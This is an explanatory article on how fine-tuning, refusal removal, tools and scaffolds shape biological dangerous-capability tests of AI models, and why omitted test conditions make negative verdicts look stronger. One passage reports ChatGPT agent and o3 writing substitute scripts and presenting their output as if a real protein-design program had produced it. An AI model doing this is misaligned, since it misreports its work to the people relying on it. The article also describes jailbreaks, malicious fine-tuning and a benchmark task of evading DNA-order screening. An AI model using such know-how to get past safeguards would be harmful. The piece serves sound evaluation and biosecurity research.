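# Reporting fine-tuning, scaffolding and tool access in tests of AI biological capabilities

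## What is a biological-capability verdict, and what does elicitation have to do with it?

Companies that build large AI models test them before release for abilities that could help someone cause mass harm, and biology is one of the main fields they test. A model that can explain to a student why an experiment failed can explain the same thing to someone trying to make a weapon. The developer publishes the results alongside the model in a model report, also called a "system card" or "model card". The report gives a verdict on whether the model reaches a stated level of dangerous capability. A negative verdict is a conclusion that it does not.

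Verdicts rest largely on test scores, and a score depends on both the model and how testers ran the test. The same model may refuse a question, answer it badly from memory, or answer it well with a search engine and a few retries. Elicitation means the steps testers take to bring out what a model can do, including prompting, further training, tools, supporting software and more computing time.

### Thresholds and verdicts

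OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds for biology and chemistry. A model reaches "High" if it gives a novice, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful counterfactual help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. Help is counterfactual only to the extent that it goes beyond what the novice could do with the tools available in 2021. A model reaches "Critical" if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, once connected to tools and equipment, it can complete the whole engineering or synthesis of a threat without human intervention.

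The level a model reaches determines what OpenAI has to do. At High, OpenAI requires strong safeguards against misuse before it deploys the model externally, and it also requires tighter security. At Critical, it commits to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Other companies write their own thresholds, but help to novices is a common concern. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, notes that Anthropic also treats it as a mark of high risk. OpenAI's wording may change, since Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August 2026 that the company was revising the framework. The two levels were still in use that November, when OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) had separate sections for tests of High and tests of Critical biological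 capability.

Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI runs a set of automated tests on every covered model. For each test it sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score at which the model may have reached the dangerous level. Staff compile the results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders. The group can decide that the model has crossed the capability threshold, decide that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an assessment by outsiders. It is supposed to weigh all the evidence, including how sound the test methods were. But if no score crosses its indicative threshold, the group may conclude that the model lacks the capability and recommend no further action. A weak test setup does the most damage here, because it can produce a misleadingly low score that ends the inquiry.

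The wording of the reports shows how much judgement is involved. In its GPT-5 report, OpenAI wrote that it had "decided to treat" one version as High in biology. In its GPT-5.6 report, it was again "treating" three models as High in biology, but it stated outright that none of them reached High in AI self-improvement. A company can also choose the higher level out of caution. ConductAtlas, a tracker of company documents, has a copy of a passage in which OpenAI says it lacked definitive evidence that a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but took a precautionary approach.

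OpenAI's wording became firmer with GPT-6.2. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes the company's finding that both models in that family "meet" the High threshold for biology and chemistry. The open question for OpenAI's flagship models is therefore whether they reach the Critical threshold. The blogger doubts that the GPT-6.2 models do but is "not so confident that they don't".

### The kinds of test

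Tests of whether a model can help make a biological weapon use stand-in tasks rather than having someone make one, and many of these tasks look like ordinary biology. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe most of their biology benchmarks as benign proxies in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI's study of its downloadable model gpt-oss.

The simplest tests are knowledge questions. SecureBio, a non-profit that evaluates risks from biotechnology, used several sets of these questions in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). The questions come from biology research and hands-on laboratory work, and SecureBio compares the model's scores with those of PhD-level experts. Some question sets elsewhere aim to test tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people in a laboratory learn from each other and rarely write down.

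Troubleshooting tests come closer to measuring the skills a beginner lacks. The model gets a protocol, the written procedure for an experiment, and has to find the mistake in it or explain an unexpected result. Someone without training can read a protocol but will find it much harder to know what to do when it fails.

Other tests require long written answers, which human experts or another AI model grade. The answer format affects the difficulty. McCaslin and colleagues point out that a multiple-choice question can contain clues to the right option. OpenAI rewrote one published set of multiple-choice protocol questions as open-ended ones to make it harder and more realistic. Scores on the two sets are therefore not comparable, even though their names are nearly the same.

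In an agentic task, the model has to carry out work over many steps. In one of SecureBio's tasks, it has to rebuild a published biological AI tool from the scientific papers that describe it. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's description of another agentic task, a simulated laboratory project that would take weeks in reality. The model had to design the experiment, operate the instruments, recover from its own mistakes and interpret the data, working with harmless organisms and without guidance after the start. OpenAI says it has no indicative threshold for this test yet, so the result can inform a judgement but cannot trigger a preset warning.

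Human uplift studies measure how much an AI model helps people with a task. Some participants work with the model and others with existing resources such as internet search, often after random assignment, and the researchers compare the two groups' performance. Of all these designs, an uplift study most closely matches the High threshold, which concerns counterfactual help to a person. It also takes far more effort than a benchmark, especially in a real laboratory. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* mentions such "wet lab" studies as research the company is investing in.

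Experts can also probe a model by hand. For GPT-6.2, OpenAI invited two leading experts in pandemic science to see whether a version without safeguards would produce sensitive ideas about existing or new threats. According to the passage Turner quotes, they found that it "shows weakness" at this kind of open-ended thinking. They had been told to use minimal, open-ended prompts to imitate an adversary without specialised knowledge. Their finding is useful evidence about that adversary, but weaker evidence about an expert who already knows what to ask, and one half of the Critical threshold concerns experts.

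### The parts of elicitation

OpenAI says it aims to approximate the full capability that the attacker in its threat model could extract. It reports using the highest system settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, and the best supporting software available. Even so, it treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what people may later get out of the model, because elicitation techniques keep improving.

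The shortfall, called the elicitation gap, is the difference between the score a test obtained and the score that better elicitation within the reach of the actor in question would obtain. If only a large company could afford the better method, the low score may still be a fair estimate for a lone novice.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, which changes its parameters, the numbers that hold what it has learned. The phrase "we fine-tuned the model" can describe very different tests, depending on the purpose of the fine-tuning.

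One purpose is to remove refusals. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal gives testers little evidence of the model's knowledge. Testers therefore use a refusal-removed version, a copy trained to comply with requests the released model would refuse. Developers often call it "helpful-only"; SecureBio and OpenAI also use "railfree" for versions without these safeguards. Turning off content filters is a different step. Filters (or classifiers) are separate programs that check the model's inputs and outputs, and turning them off leaves the model's trained refusals in place. SecureBio tested three versions of GPT-6.2 Astra built on the same underlying model: one with the biological filters off, one railfree, and one with the public product's full safeguards.

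Removing refusals is not meant to teach a model any biology, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the training used to do it may degrade performance. They cite an OpenAI report in which the version with safeguards beat the version without them on two chemical and biological tests. A score obtained after removing refusals may therefore not reflect the best the model can do.

Domain fine-tuning is further training on material from one field, here biology, to improve a model's ability in that field. Developers have good commercial and scientific reasons to do it. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a model for biology and drug discovery that the company made by further training its general model, GPT-5.5, and offers only to vetted organisations. Because the same skills serve medicine and weapons, as Wallace and colleagues observe, training a model for ordinary science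 could also increase its dangerous capabilities.

In worst-case fine-tuning, testers imitate a capable attacker to estimate the most harm a released model could be used to cause. OpenAI calls this malicious fine-tuning, and its gpt-oss study combined refusal removal with domain training. A report that mentions only a "helpful-only" model has not described a worst-case test.

Tool access means letting the model use outside resources during the test. Web browsing lets it look up a fact it never learned or check one it recalls unreliably. Code execution lets it write and run programs to do calculations, analyse data and test its own work. Specialised biological software includes scientific databases and models built for a single task, such as generating protein structures. These models take expertise to operate, so a general model that can run them removes an obstacle for users who lack that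 expertise.

The last two are becoming harder to separate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that the company's latest general models, using only reasoning and ordinary coding tools, matched or beat specialised models on most of the protein tasks it tried, though they remained clearly weak at predicting complete protein structures. These are the developer's own results. If they hold up, withholding biological software while allowing code limits a model less than it seems to.

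A scaffold is the software around a model that lets it work in many steps, keep notes, call tools and retry. A model without one typically answers a question in a single response, while a model with one can make a plan, search, and start again if the result contradicts the plan. Two testers can give the same model the same browser and get different results because one built a better scaffold.

Testers also limit how long the model may work, how many tokens (the word fragments it reads and writes) it may use, and how many attempts it gets. They then choose whether to report the average attempt or the best one. The best attempt is the relevant one if an attacker can recognise a good answer, but otherwise the average may be closer to what the attacker would end up using.

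### One question under four conditions

Suppose a test question describes a laboratory that followed a protocol for growing a virus and obtained almost no virus. The model receives the protocol and the laboratory's notes and must identify which step went wrong. The answer depends on a detail in an obscure product manual and on some practical experience in interpreting it.

The testers first put the question to the released model, which refuses to answer because the question contains the word "virus". If they mark the refusal as a wrong answer, the model scores zero. If they drop refused questions before calculating the score, as SecureBio does for its knowledge benchmarks, the question doesn't count toward the result. Either way, the testers can't tell from the score whether the model could have answered correctly. This condition tests a safeguard, which is worth testing but is different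 from capability.

Next they ask the refusal-removed version, which answers but confidently identifies the wrong step as the problem. The testers now know that the model could not produce the answer from what it had stored, at least with this prompt and this budget, but not whether it could have looked the answer up.

So they give the refusal-removed version a browser. It finds the manual but skips the important line because it fails to connect it to the notes. This failure is more informative than the previous one because the model had access to the fact and could not use it. An attacker with an internet connection would be in much the same position.

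Finally, the testers train that version further on biology, leave the browser on and ask again. This time it connects the manual with the notes and names the right step. The question has not changed and the model started from the same parameters, yet a report could truthfully record a refusal, two wrong answers or a correct one. (The outcomes are invented. Extra training might equally have made no difference.)

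An ablation repeats a test with one condition changed, to show how much that condition matters. Publishing all four results would show readers where the change occurred. If the details of a condition would help an attacker, the developer can show them privately to an outside party. That party then publishes an attestation, which states that it has seen the withheld details and what it concluded from them.

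### Closed and open weights

Which of the four conditions matters most depends on how the developer releases the model. A closed model runs on computers that the developer controls, so the developer can filter requests and answers, watch for suspicious use, close accounts, repair weaknesses, and decide whether customers may fine-tune the model. The refusal-removed version is still relevant because users may find ways to get past the model's refusals and because, as SecureBio notes, developers may switch filters off for trusted customers. Domain fine-tuning by outsiders is less likely as long as the developer does not offer it and nobody steals the parameters.

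An open-weight model is one whose parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and retrain. Its developer cannot force a filter on someone who runs the model on their own hardware, and cannot recall the copies. Wallace and colleagues see a key flaw in judging such a model by how often the released version refuses, because a determined attacker will modify it. The attacker can add a browser, build a scaffold, use more computing time and train the model on biology, either now or several years later with methods that did not exist when the developer tested it.

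OpenAI's framework reflects this difference. It says testers should match their elicitation to the access attackers will have, for example by fine-tuning a model before its weights are released. Opening an existing model to fine-tuning or publishing its weights can also make the earlier capability assessment out of date and require a new one, even if the model itself hasn't changed. A negative verdict that was reasonable while the model ran only on the company's servers may have been reached without the fine-tuning tests that matter once people can download it.

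## Why does leaving out the test conditions make a negative verdict look stronger?

Test conditions matter more when a model fails than when it succeeds. If a model solves a hard laboratory problem with a browser and ten attempts, readers need to know little else about the test to accept that it can solve the problem. If it fails, they learn only that the ability did not appear under those conditions.

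A success can also mislead, because the questions may have been in the model's training data or the model may have guessed the answers to a multiple-choice test. But testers can check for this by writing new questions or asking for written answers. It is much harder to check whether a failure came from something the testers didn't try, because there are so many things they could have tried.

McCaslin and colleagues point out that readers of a model report may be unable to tell why a score was low. The model may lack the ability, the testers may have failed to bring it out, or safeguards may have suppressed it without anyone trying hard to get round them. Only the first explanation supports a negative verdict about capability. Refusals alone can produce a score of zero, as OpenAI found with gpt-oss. McCaslin and colleagues also warn about developers who publish results only for models with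 safeguards switched on. Such a model looks less dangerous than it will be if someone later finds a way past the safeguards, known as a jailbreak.

### The score as a lower bound

The argument is easier to check in symbols. Let S(c) be the average score a model gets under conditions c, meaning a particular combination of prompts, training, tools, scaffold and computing budget. Let A be the set of all conditions that the attacker in question could create. The score that matters for safety is the best one in that set:

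S* = the maximum of S(c) over every c in A

Testers try one set of conditions, c₀, or a handful. If the attacker could create c₀ as well, then

S(c₀) ≤ S*

so the observed score is a lower bound on the best score within the attacker's reach. The difference, G = S* − S(c₀), is the elicitation gap. Nobody can measure it directly, because that would mean trying everything in A. Testers have to estimate an upper limit for it, G_max, and give their reasons. If T is the score at which the model would count as dangerous, they can rule the capability out only when

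S(c₀) + G_max < T

Ruling it in takes less. If S(c₀) is already at or above T, the size of the gap makes no difference.

Suppose the danger line is 60 and the model scores 45. If the testers can defend an upper limit of 10 points on what better fine-tuning, scaffolding and tools could add, the model could reach 55 at most, and they can rule the capability out. If the best limit they can defend is 20 points, the model could reach 65, and they can't rule it out. A reader who sees only the 45 and the 60 will probably treat the 15-point difference as a safety margin, which assumes that the model couldn't have scored any higher.

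Small shortfalls in several parts of a test setup can combine into a large gap between the measured result and what the best setup would achieve. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) illustrate this in *Frontier Lag* with nine elements of a setup, such as prompting, tools and reasoning settings. If each one retains 95% of the best setup's performance, the nine together retain 63%. At 90% each, they retain 39%. The calculation multiplies these percentages as if the losses were independent, which they concede is a simplification, since more computing time can make up for part of a missing scaffold.

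Scores vary from run to run, so the inequality must also include a margin for statistical error to rule out a capability. T is a threshold on a test, and someone still has to connect it to harm outside the test.

### What silence does to the odds

The numbers in this example are invented, because nobody has measured the quantities that determine how much a missing description of the test conditions matters. A reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model has a dangerous capability. The testers then announce a negative result. If the model lacks the capability, the test is negative 95% of the time. If the model has it, the test misses it 60% of the time under weak elicitation and 15% under strong elicitation.

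Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, divides the chance of a capable model with a negative result by the chance of any negative result. Under weak elicitation:

(0.30 × 0.60) / (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.95) = 0.180 / 0.845 ≈ 0.21

Under strong elicitation:

(0.30 × 0.15) / (0.30 × 0.15 + 0.70 × 0.95) = 0.045 / 0.710 ≈ 0.06

A negative result under strong elicitation cuts the reader's 30% estimate that the model has the capability by about four-fifths, while one under weak elicitation cuts it by less than a third. A positive result would have been informative in either case, raising the estimate to about 77% after weak elicitation and about 88% after strong.

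Now suppose the report leaves out how hard the testers tried to elicit the capability, and the reader thinks weak and strong elicitation equally likely. The chance of a miss is then the average of 60% and 15%, or 37.5%, and the reader's probability that the model has the capability is about 0.14. If the report had described the test, that probability would have been 0.21 for weak elicitation and 0.06 for strong. Leaving out the description therefore makes a negative result look stronger than it is if the elicitation was weak, and weaker than it is if the elicitation was strong.

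A more suspicious reader will consider which testers tend to leave out their methods. If strong and weak testers write equal numbers of reports, but strong testers describe their methods 80% of the time and weak testers only 20%, then four out of five reports that omit the methods come from weak testers. The chance of missing a real capability rises to 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.51. The reader then puts the probability that the model has the capability at about 0.19, nearly as high as if the testers had disclosed weak elicitation.

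| What the reader knows (invented numbers) | Chance that the model is capable |
|---|---|
| No test yet | 0.30 |
| Negative result, weak elicitation | 0.21 |
| Negative result, no description, and strong testers usually give one | 0.19 |
| Negative result, no description, and silence carries no information | 0.14 |
| Negative result, strong elicitation | 0.06 |

What readers can infer from missing test conditions depends on why they think the testers left them out. Careful testers may withhold them because an account of worst-case fine-tuning could help an attacker. If the two disclosure rates were swapped, so that strong testers disclosed less often, the same omission would lower the reader's estimate to about 0.10. Readers would not have to guess the reason if they had an attestation.

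### A trial that found no significant difference

The best-known negative result in this field comes from a laboratory study with an unusually careful description of its conditions. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group had the internet with AI tools blocked, and the other had the internet plus large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The materials were harmless and the tasks were deliberately unconnected. The researchers who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

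The main measure was whether people completed a core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was far from statistically significant.

The AI group did better on other measures. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more people completed the step in the AI group. After the trial, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes a moderate reduction, no effect, and more than a doubling.

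So few people finished the core sequence that the trial had little chance of detecting a moderate effect. A finding of "no significant difference" in such a trial is therefore a much weaker claim than "no difference". Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, they calculate that they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

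What the AI group had to work with is the other half of the result:

- **Models.** Participants could use Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5, and several OpenAI models including o3. GPT-5 arrived with about two weeks to go and Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week.
- **Safeguards.** The models ran without safety classifiers. The description of the AI group's access mentions no refusal-removed version, so the models' trained refusals may have remained.
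- **Tools and scaffolds.** That description lists families of models, with no account of whether browsing or code execution was on inside them. It mentions no added scaffold and no fine-tuning. Participants could search the web themselves, and could upload photographs for the models to examine.
- **Users.** Everyone had four hours of general training in using LLMs before the trial began.

The users belong on that list because they elicit the models' capabilities in a trial like this. Some wrote almost nothing to the models in eight weeks, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. But heavier users did no better at cell culture than lighter ones, so it isn't clear that more use would have changed the result. The researchers suspect that effective use takes prompting skill the participants hadn't developed.

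The DNA assembly task gives a better idea of what different conditions might have changed. The models had to analyse sequences and recommend the right fragments and reagents, and they often got these wrong. People with AI placed their first orders for materials sooner than the internet group, but the two groups ordered the correct materials at similar rates. Hong and colleagues note that newer systems built for biology, such as Biomni Lab, make far fewer errors in this kind of sequence analysis. A trial that gave novices a system like that would test the same threat under quite different conditions. Hong and colleagues also warn that their result may be unsuitable as an estimate of worst-case risk, or of what happens when developers build scaffolds and tools on top of the models.

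Their warning appears in the discussion. The abstract dates the models to mid-2025 and mentions the modest benefit, but it doesn't mention the absence of classifiers, the four hours of training or the caution about added tools. Active Site, which ran the trial, was also fairly careful in its public account. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the AI as mid-2025 models, limits its finding of no significant advantage to its "most demanding measure", and immediately reports the positive trend.

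*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, describes the trial slightly imprecisely. It calls the participants "153 undergrads", when about a fifth were not undergraduates, and says the AI group had "frontier LLMs" from three companies. That was accurate in the summer of 2025, but by March 2026, when the commentary appeared, a reader could easily have taken "frontier" to mean newer models than the ones in the trial, although the commentary does give the paper's title and date. If the finding were shortened further to "AI doesn't help novices make viruses", it would cover every model and setup, most of which nobody in the trial used.

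A survey of forecasters gives some evidence of how informed readers took the trial's result. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that the forecasters' estimates of biological risks moved into a notably narrower range after they learned the result and saw each other's estimates. Because they received both kinds of information, the narrowing can't show how much the trial itself persuaded them, and it doesn't show that their estimates became more accurate.

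### Missing conditions in academic papers

Most papers that test AI models describe much less than Hong and colleagues did. The *Frontier Lag* audit, first posted in May 2026 and revised that September, measured how much less. Gringras and Salahshoor searched a large index of academic work for papers from January 2022 to the start of April 2026 that mentioned language models. They found 112,303 candidates and kept 18,574 that tested named models on practical tasks, mainly in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. Biosecurity was not one of their fields. They used a language model to extract the details from each paper and checked its output against a sample they had coded by hand. They could obtain the full text of 4,766 papers, about a quarter of those they kept.

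The full texts left out a great deal:

| Detail disclosed in the full text | Share of papers to which it applied |
|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.9% |
| Whether reasoning mode was on | 21.2% |
| Date of the evaluation | 18.4% |
| Tool use | 5.6% |
| Every applicable setting | 1.18% |

Reasoning mode is a setting in which a model works through a problem at length before answering. Many readers read only the abstract, but just 2.2% of abstracts on models with such a mode said whether it was on. The share of papers disclosing every applicable setting rose from 0.6% in 2023 to only 3% in early 2026. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an earlier audit of 159 medical papers in leading journals that found a similar imbalance. Nearly all of those papers gave the model's version, but only 6.3% reported on web access.

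Some of these omissions are probably harmless. If a paper never mentions tools, the test most likely used none, and a reader who assumes so will usually be right. The omission becomes a problem when the conclusion is broader than the test. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general rather than about the models tested, and the practice is becoming more common. A reader told that "AI" fails at diagnosis has no reason to wonder whether the test covered only one small model without tools.

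The models were often weak, too. The audit compared each paper's best model with the strongest one available at the time, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The median paper was 10.45 points behind. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.5's lead over the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet is only about three-quarters as large. Among the 746 papers that gave test dates and could be compared, the median gap was only 3.52 points.

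This is only weak evidence that people who disclose more also test better, which is the assumption behind the suspicious reader's 0.19. For papers that gave no date, the audit assumed testing took place 180 days before publication. If it had assumed a full year, the overall median would have dropped to 3.83 points, so this assumption could account for most of the difference.

The audit also found no clear sign that authors reach negative conclusions by choosing weaker models. If anything, papers with negative findings tested models slightly closer to the frontier than papers with positive ones, by 0.29 points, though the margin of error included zero. Gringras and Salahshoor don't claim that better-described tests would have had different results. But leaving out the test conditions weakens a negative finding more than a positive one, because readers can accept a success without knowing whether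 the model had tools.

### Objections

If every score is only a lower bound, it can seem that no negative result could ever be enough to rule out a capability. There is always another prompt to try or a better scaffold to build, so even if a developer has done everything anyone suggested, critics could still say it should have done more.

The inequality requires only a defensible limit on the gap, not proof that the gap is zero, and only for the conditions one kind of attacker could create. Testers can gather evidence for such a limit by adding tools, then more attempts, then domain fine-tuning, and measuring how far each step raises the score. If the gains shrink to almost nothing while the score is still far below the danger line, a large hidden gap becomes less likely, though the testers may have run out of ideas before reaching the limit of the model's ability. In the invented example,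 the strong test still left a 6% chance that the model was capable. Whether that is low enough depends on how bad the harm would be, and no test can settle that. The objection is strongest for open-weight models, because the set of things an attacker could try keeps growing after release.

A verdict can also exaggerate the danger, because a team of specialists with a large computing budget may get results from a model that no lone novice would. The trial gives this complaint some support. Its participants had access to strong models for eight weeks and struggled to get accurate, specific help from them.

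Giving a model more help than an attacker could arrange weakens only a positive verdict. If the model still fails, the negative verdict is stronger. A developer worried about overstating the danger therefore has good reason to publish the test conditions, so that readers can judge which attackers the result applies to. The help available to attackers can also change. One skilled person can build a scaffold that thousands of unskilled people then use, and Hong and colleagues mention user-friendly interfaces among the additions that their result may not cover. A test limited to what novices can do today also has little bearing on what experts can do.

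A more basic objection is that high test scores don't translate into real help, so it matters little whether a score should have been higher. In an account published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, a researcher who worked on the trial recalls that o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Yet the trial group that could use o3 did no better on the core sequence than the other group. A plausible reason, suggested by Hong and colleagues, is that experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. Both groups said YouTube was more helpful than any single AI model.

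If benchmarks exaggerate real-world help, a developer has more reason to be reassured by a model's low score, but only if the model really can't do better. A reader can't judge that without the test conditions. Poor elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is, while an unrealistic benchmark makes it look more useful to an attacker than it is, and nobody has shown that these errors cancel out.

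The trial may also have tested the models when they were still weak at giving lab advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, November 2026) describes an analysis of the participants' conversations by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. The models often gave incorrect advice, so the novices' lack of practical skill was not the only thing holding them back. In a graphic at the top of the article, a mid-2025 model recommends the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong method for joining them, while a 2026 model gets both right. Better advice might still fail to get a beginner through the practical work, and finding out would take another trial with current models.

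## How much do browsing, code execution and scaffolds change the results?

Giving a model tools or a different scaffold can leave its score unchanged or move it by more than 30 percentage points. A browser adds little when a question tests knowledge the model already has, and more when the answer is in a paper the model has to find. Testers therefore can't use the gain measured on one test to set a limit on the elicitation gap for another.

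### Deep research with and without a browser

In February 2025 OpenAI launched deep research, a system that searches the web over many steps and writes up what it finds. The company ran several of its biology tests both with the browser and without it. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* reports small gains:

| Biology test | Gain from browsing |
|---|---|
| Open-ended questions on faulty lab protocols (ProtocolQA) | 1 point (27% to 28%) |
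| Short-answer questions on lab protocols (BioLP-Bench) | 2 points |
| Multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology (WMDP) | 3 points (to 90%) |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 4 points |

The last figure is uncertain. OpenAI gives the scores "with and without browsing" as 68% and 72%, which would mean that browsing lowered the score, but then reports a 4% uplift from browsing. One of those statements presumably has the order wrong.

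Browsing also helped on 350 unpublished virology troubleshooting questions. OpenAI says the model found useful background online, since it could not have found the answers themselves. With browsing, the launched version scored 55% and a research version without the launch safety training scored 62%. That 7-point difference is larger than any gain in the table. The choice of version mattered even more on long written questions about creating biological threats, where the research version scored above 20% in every category without a browser, while the launched version refused and scored zero on the physical steps.

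OpenAI takes the small gains from browsing on published tests as a sign that the model wasn't finding the answers online. The small gains may also mean that a browser is little help in spotting a mistake in a protocol, which takes experience as well as facts. They are smaller than Wallace and colleagues' account would suggest. Wallace and colleagues wrote that they trained gpt-oss to browse because OpenAI's past work had shown that browsing substantially improves biology scores.

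The same system's hacking tests show that browsing can greatly raise a score by letting the model look up answers. OpenAI used public "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the model has to break into a deliberately weak system and find a hidden string. Deep research solved 91% of the college-level puzzles with browsing and 55% without. But many of the puzzles had solutions online, and the model often found them. When OpenAI removed the attempts in which it had found hints or solutions, the success rate per attempt on college-level puzzles fell from 56.8% to 39%, and the difference between scores with and without browsing was within the margin of error.

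Testers call this contamination. Removing contaminated attempts is a rough correction, because the model might have solved some of those puzzles without the hint. OpenAI also adjusted the research version's settings and available tools to improve its performance without browsing, but didn't do so for the runs with browsing, so comparing the two sets of runs would show the combined effect of the browser and the tuning.

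### Did tools make ChatGPT agent "High"?

ChatGPT agent, launched in July 2025, combined deep research with a browser it could operate visually and a terminal for running code. OpenAI treated it as High in biology as a precaution. In its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI explained that the agent improved slightly on earlier models that were already close to the threshold, and that several such small improvements could together carry a model across it. OpenAI did not say how much of the improvement, if any, came from tools.

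The automated tests don't show a big jump. With browsing on, a version of the agent with refusals removed did no better than earlier models on the virology questions. It had the highest score on the open-ended protocol questions, but that was still below the median expert's 42%. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a post by a blogger who reviews companies' safety claims, similarly found that the agent performed much like o3 on OpenAI's dangerous-capability tests. OpenAI gave o3 a browser in some of these comparisons too, so the similar results don't mean the tools were useless.

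SecureBio's outside assessment has the best evidence that tools mattered. Its staff found that the agent did about as well as o3 on tasks that didn't require consulting many sources, and better on tasks that did. They gave it ten very hard biology questions that depended on a thorough literature search, such as finding a fact published in only one paper. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 had averaged 1.5 over ten runs. SecureBio had deliberately picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, so the result shows where search can help but is weak evidence of the average gain. On 15 hard virology questions, the agent failed just as o3 had.

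An accident during the testing shows how much results can depend on the way a system uses its tools. While SecureBio was testing the agent on two other question sets, the agent apparently switched from running long chains of searches, reasoning and code to answering after a single reasoning step, which usually took about 15 seconds. It scored below o3 on those questions. The description "ChatGPT agent with browsing" would have been accurate both before and after the change, so readers could not have told from it which behaviour was tested.

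The agent also failed to install or run a program for designing proteins. It wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as if it had come from the real program, which o3 had also done after similar failures. That is a real weakness in the model, but a tester who had installed the program beforehand would instead have learned whether the model could use it. OpenAI's seven invited experts rated the agent lower on tasks requiring tools than on questions, and OpenAI suggests technical glitches may have been partly responsible.

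The tools seem to have contributed to the High classification mainly by making obscure literature easier to find and combine, which SecureBio thought would be particularly useful to a malicious actor. The automated scores and SecureBio's small samples are not enough to measure that contribution.

### Biology tasks that need tools

Most of those tests are questions that a model can at least attempt from memory. Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on *ABC-Bench*, a set of tasks from SecureBio that require software. The models had to design DNA fragments that join into a longer sequence, write code for a liquid-handling laboratory robot, and get a sequence past the screening that DNA suppliers apply to orders. They had a command line and Python for every task, web search for the robot and screening tasks, and the manufacturer's simulator for the robot task. Each model attempted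 each task ten times at its highest reasoning setting.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had perfect scores on the robot task, where biologists with programming experience averaged 20%. On the screening task, three of the newest models refused every attempt. Liu and colleagues didn't run the models without tools, so the scores describe each model together with its tools.

A follow-up in a real laboratory comes closer to comparing conditions. OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote the code for a robot to join pieces of DNA. When the code failed to load, a human assistant pasted the error message back and asked for a correction. Once the code loaded, the assistant ran it unchanged. All three experiments produced the right DNA, a higher success rate than in the simulated version of the task. Liu and colleagues suspect that the model didn't always check its work in the simulator, whereas in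 the laboratory it received every error until the code ran. The laboratory setup also included photographs of the robot's deck and the supplier's instructions, so the feedback may not explain the whole difference. Still, the model plausibly had a useful tool and didn't use it enough, which a scaffold that ran the simulator automatically could fix.

The human scores depend on tools too. The biologists had to write Python for tasks that many would normally do with dedicated DNA design software, and Liu and colleagues think this may have lowered their scores. So the finding that AI beats experts on these tasks comes from a setup that suited the models better than the people.

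*Deterministic access to global viral sequence data enables robust agentic scientific discovery* (2026) makes a more direct comparison. It tested six AI agents on retrieving sets of viral genetic sequences, a routine job in tracking outbreaks. At least four of the agents already had web search and code execution. Performance "improved substantially" and became more consistent between agents when they were told to use a tool built for this kind of retrieval. Tools that look equivalent in a short description can therefore perform very differently. For example, an agent with a browser can reach a public database and still return the wrong number of records.

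High-quality tools may also mask differences between models, as Meta cautions in its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026). If a tool does the hard part, a weak model and a strong one may get the same score. The report covers a small downloadable coding model and includes tool-assisted versions of two biology tests, one on scientific literature and one on genetic sequences. The caution matters especially for this report because Meta concluded that its model was unlikely to add to the risk since it performed no better than similar models already available.

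Using more compute doesn't always improve results. Wallace and colleagues had gpt-oss answer multiple-choice biology questions many times and took the most common answer, but this didn't improve its performance.

### The same models in three scaffolds

In *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved without Expensive Retraining* (2023), Davidson and colleagues estimated that matching the gain from most of the tools, prompting methods and scaffolds they surveyed would take more than five times as much training compute. Later studies mostly report gains in test scores. In one of the largest gains, reported by Pimpale and colleagues (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of a set of software problems with light elicitation and 62.2% with heavy elicitation.

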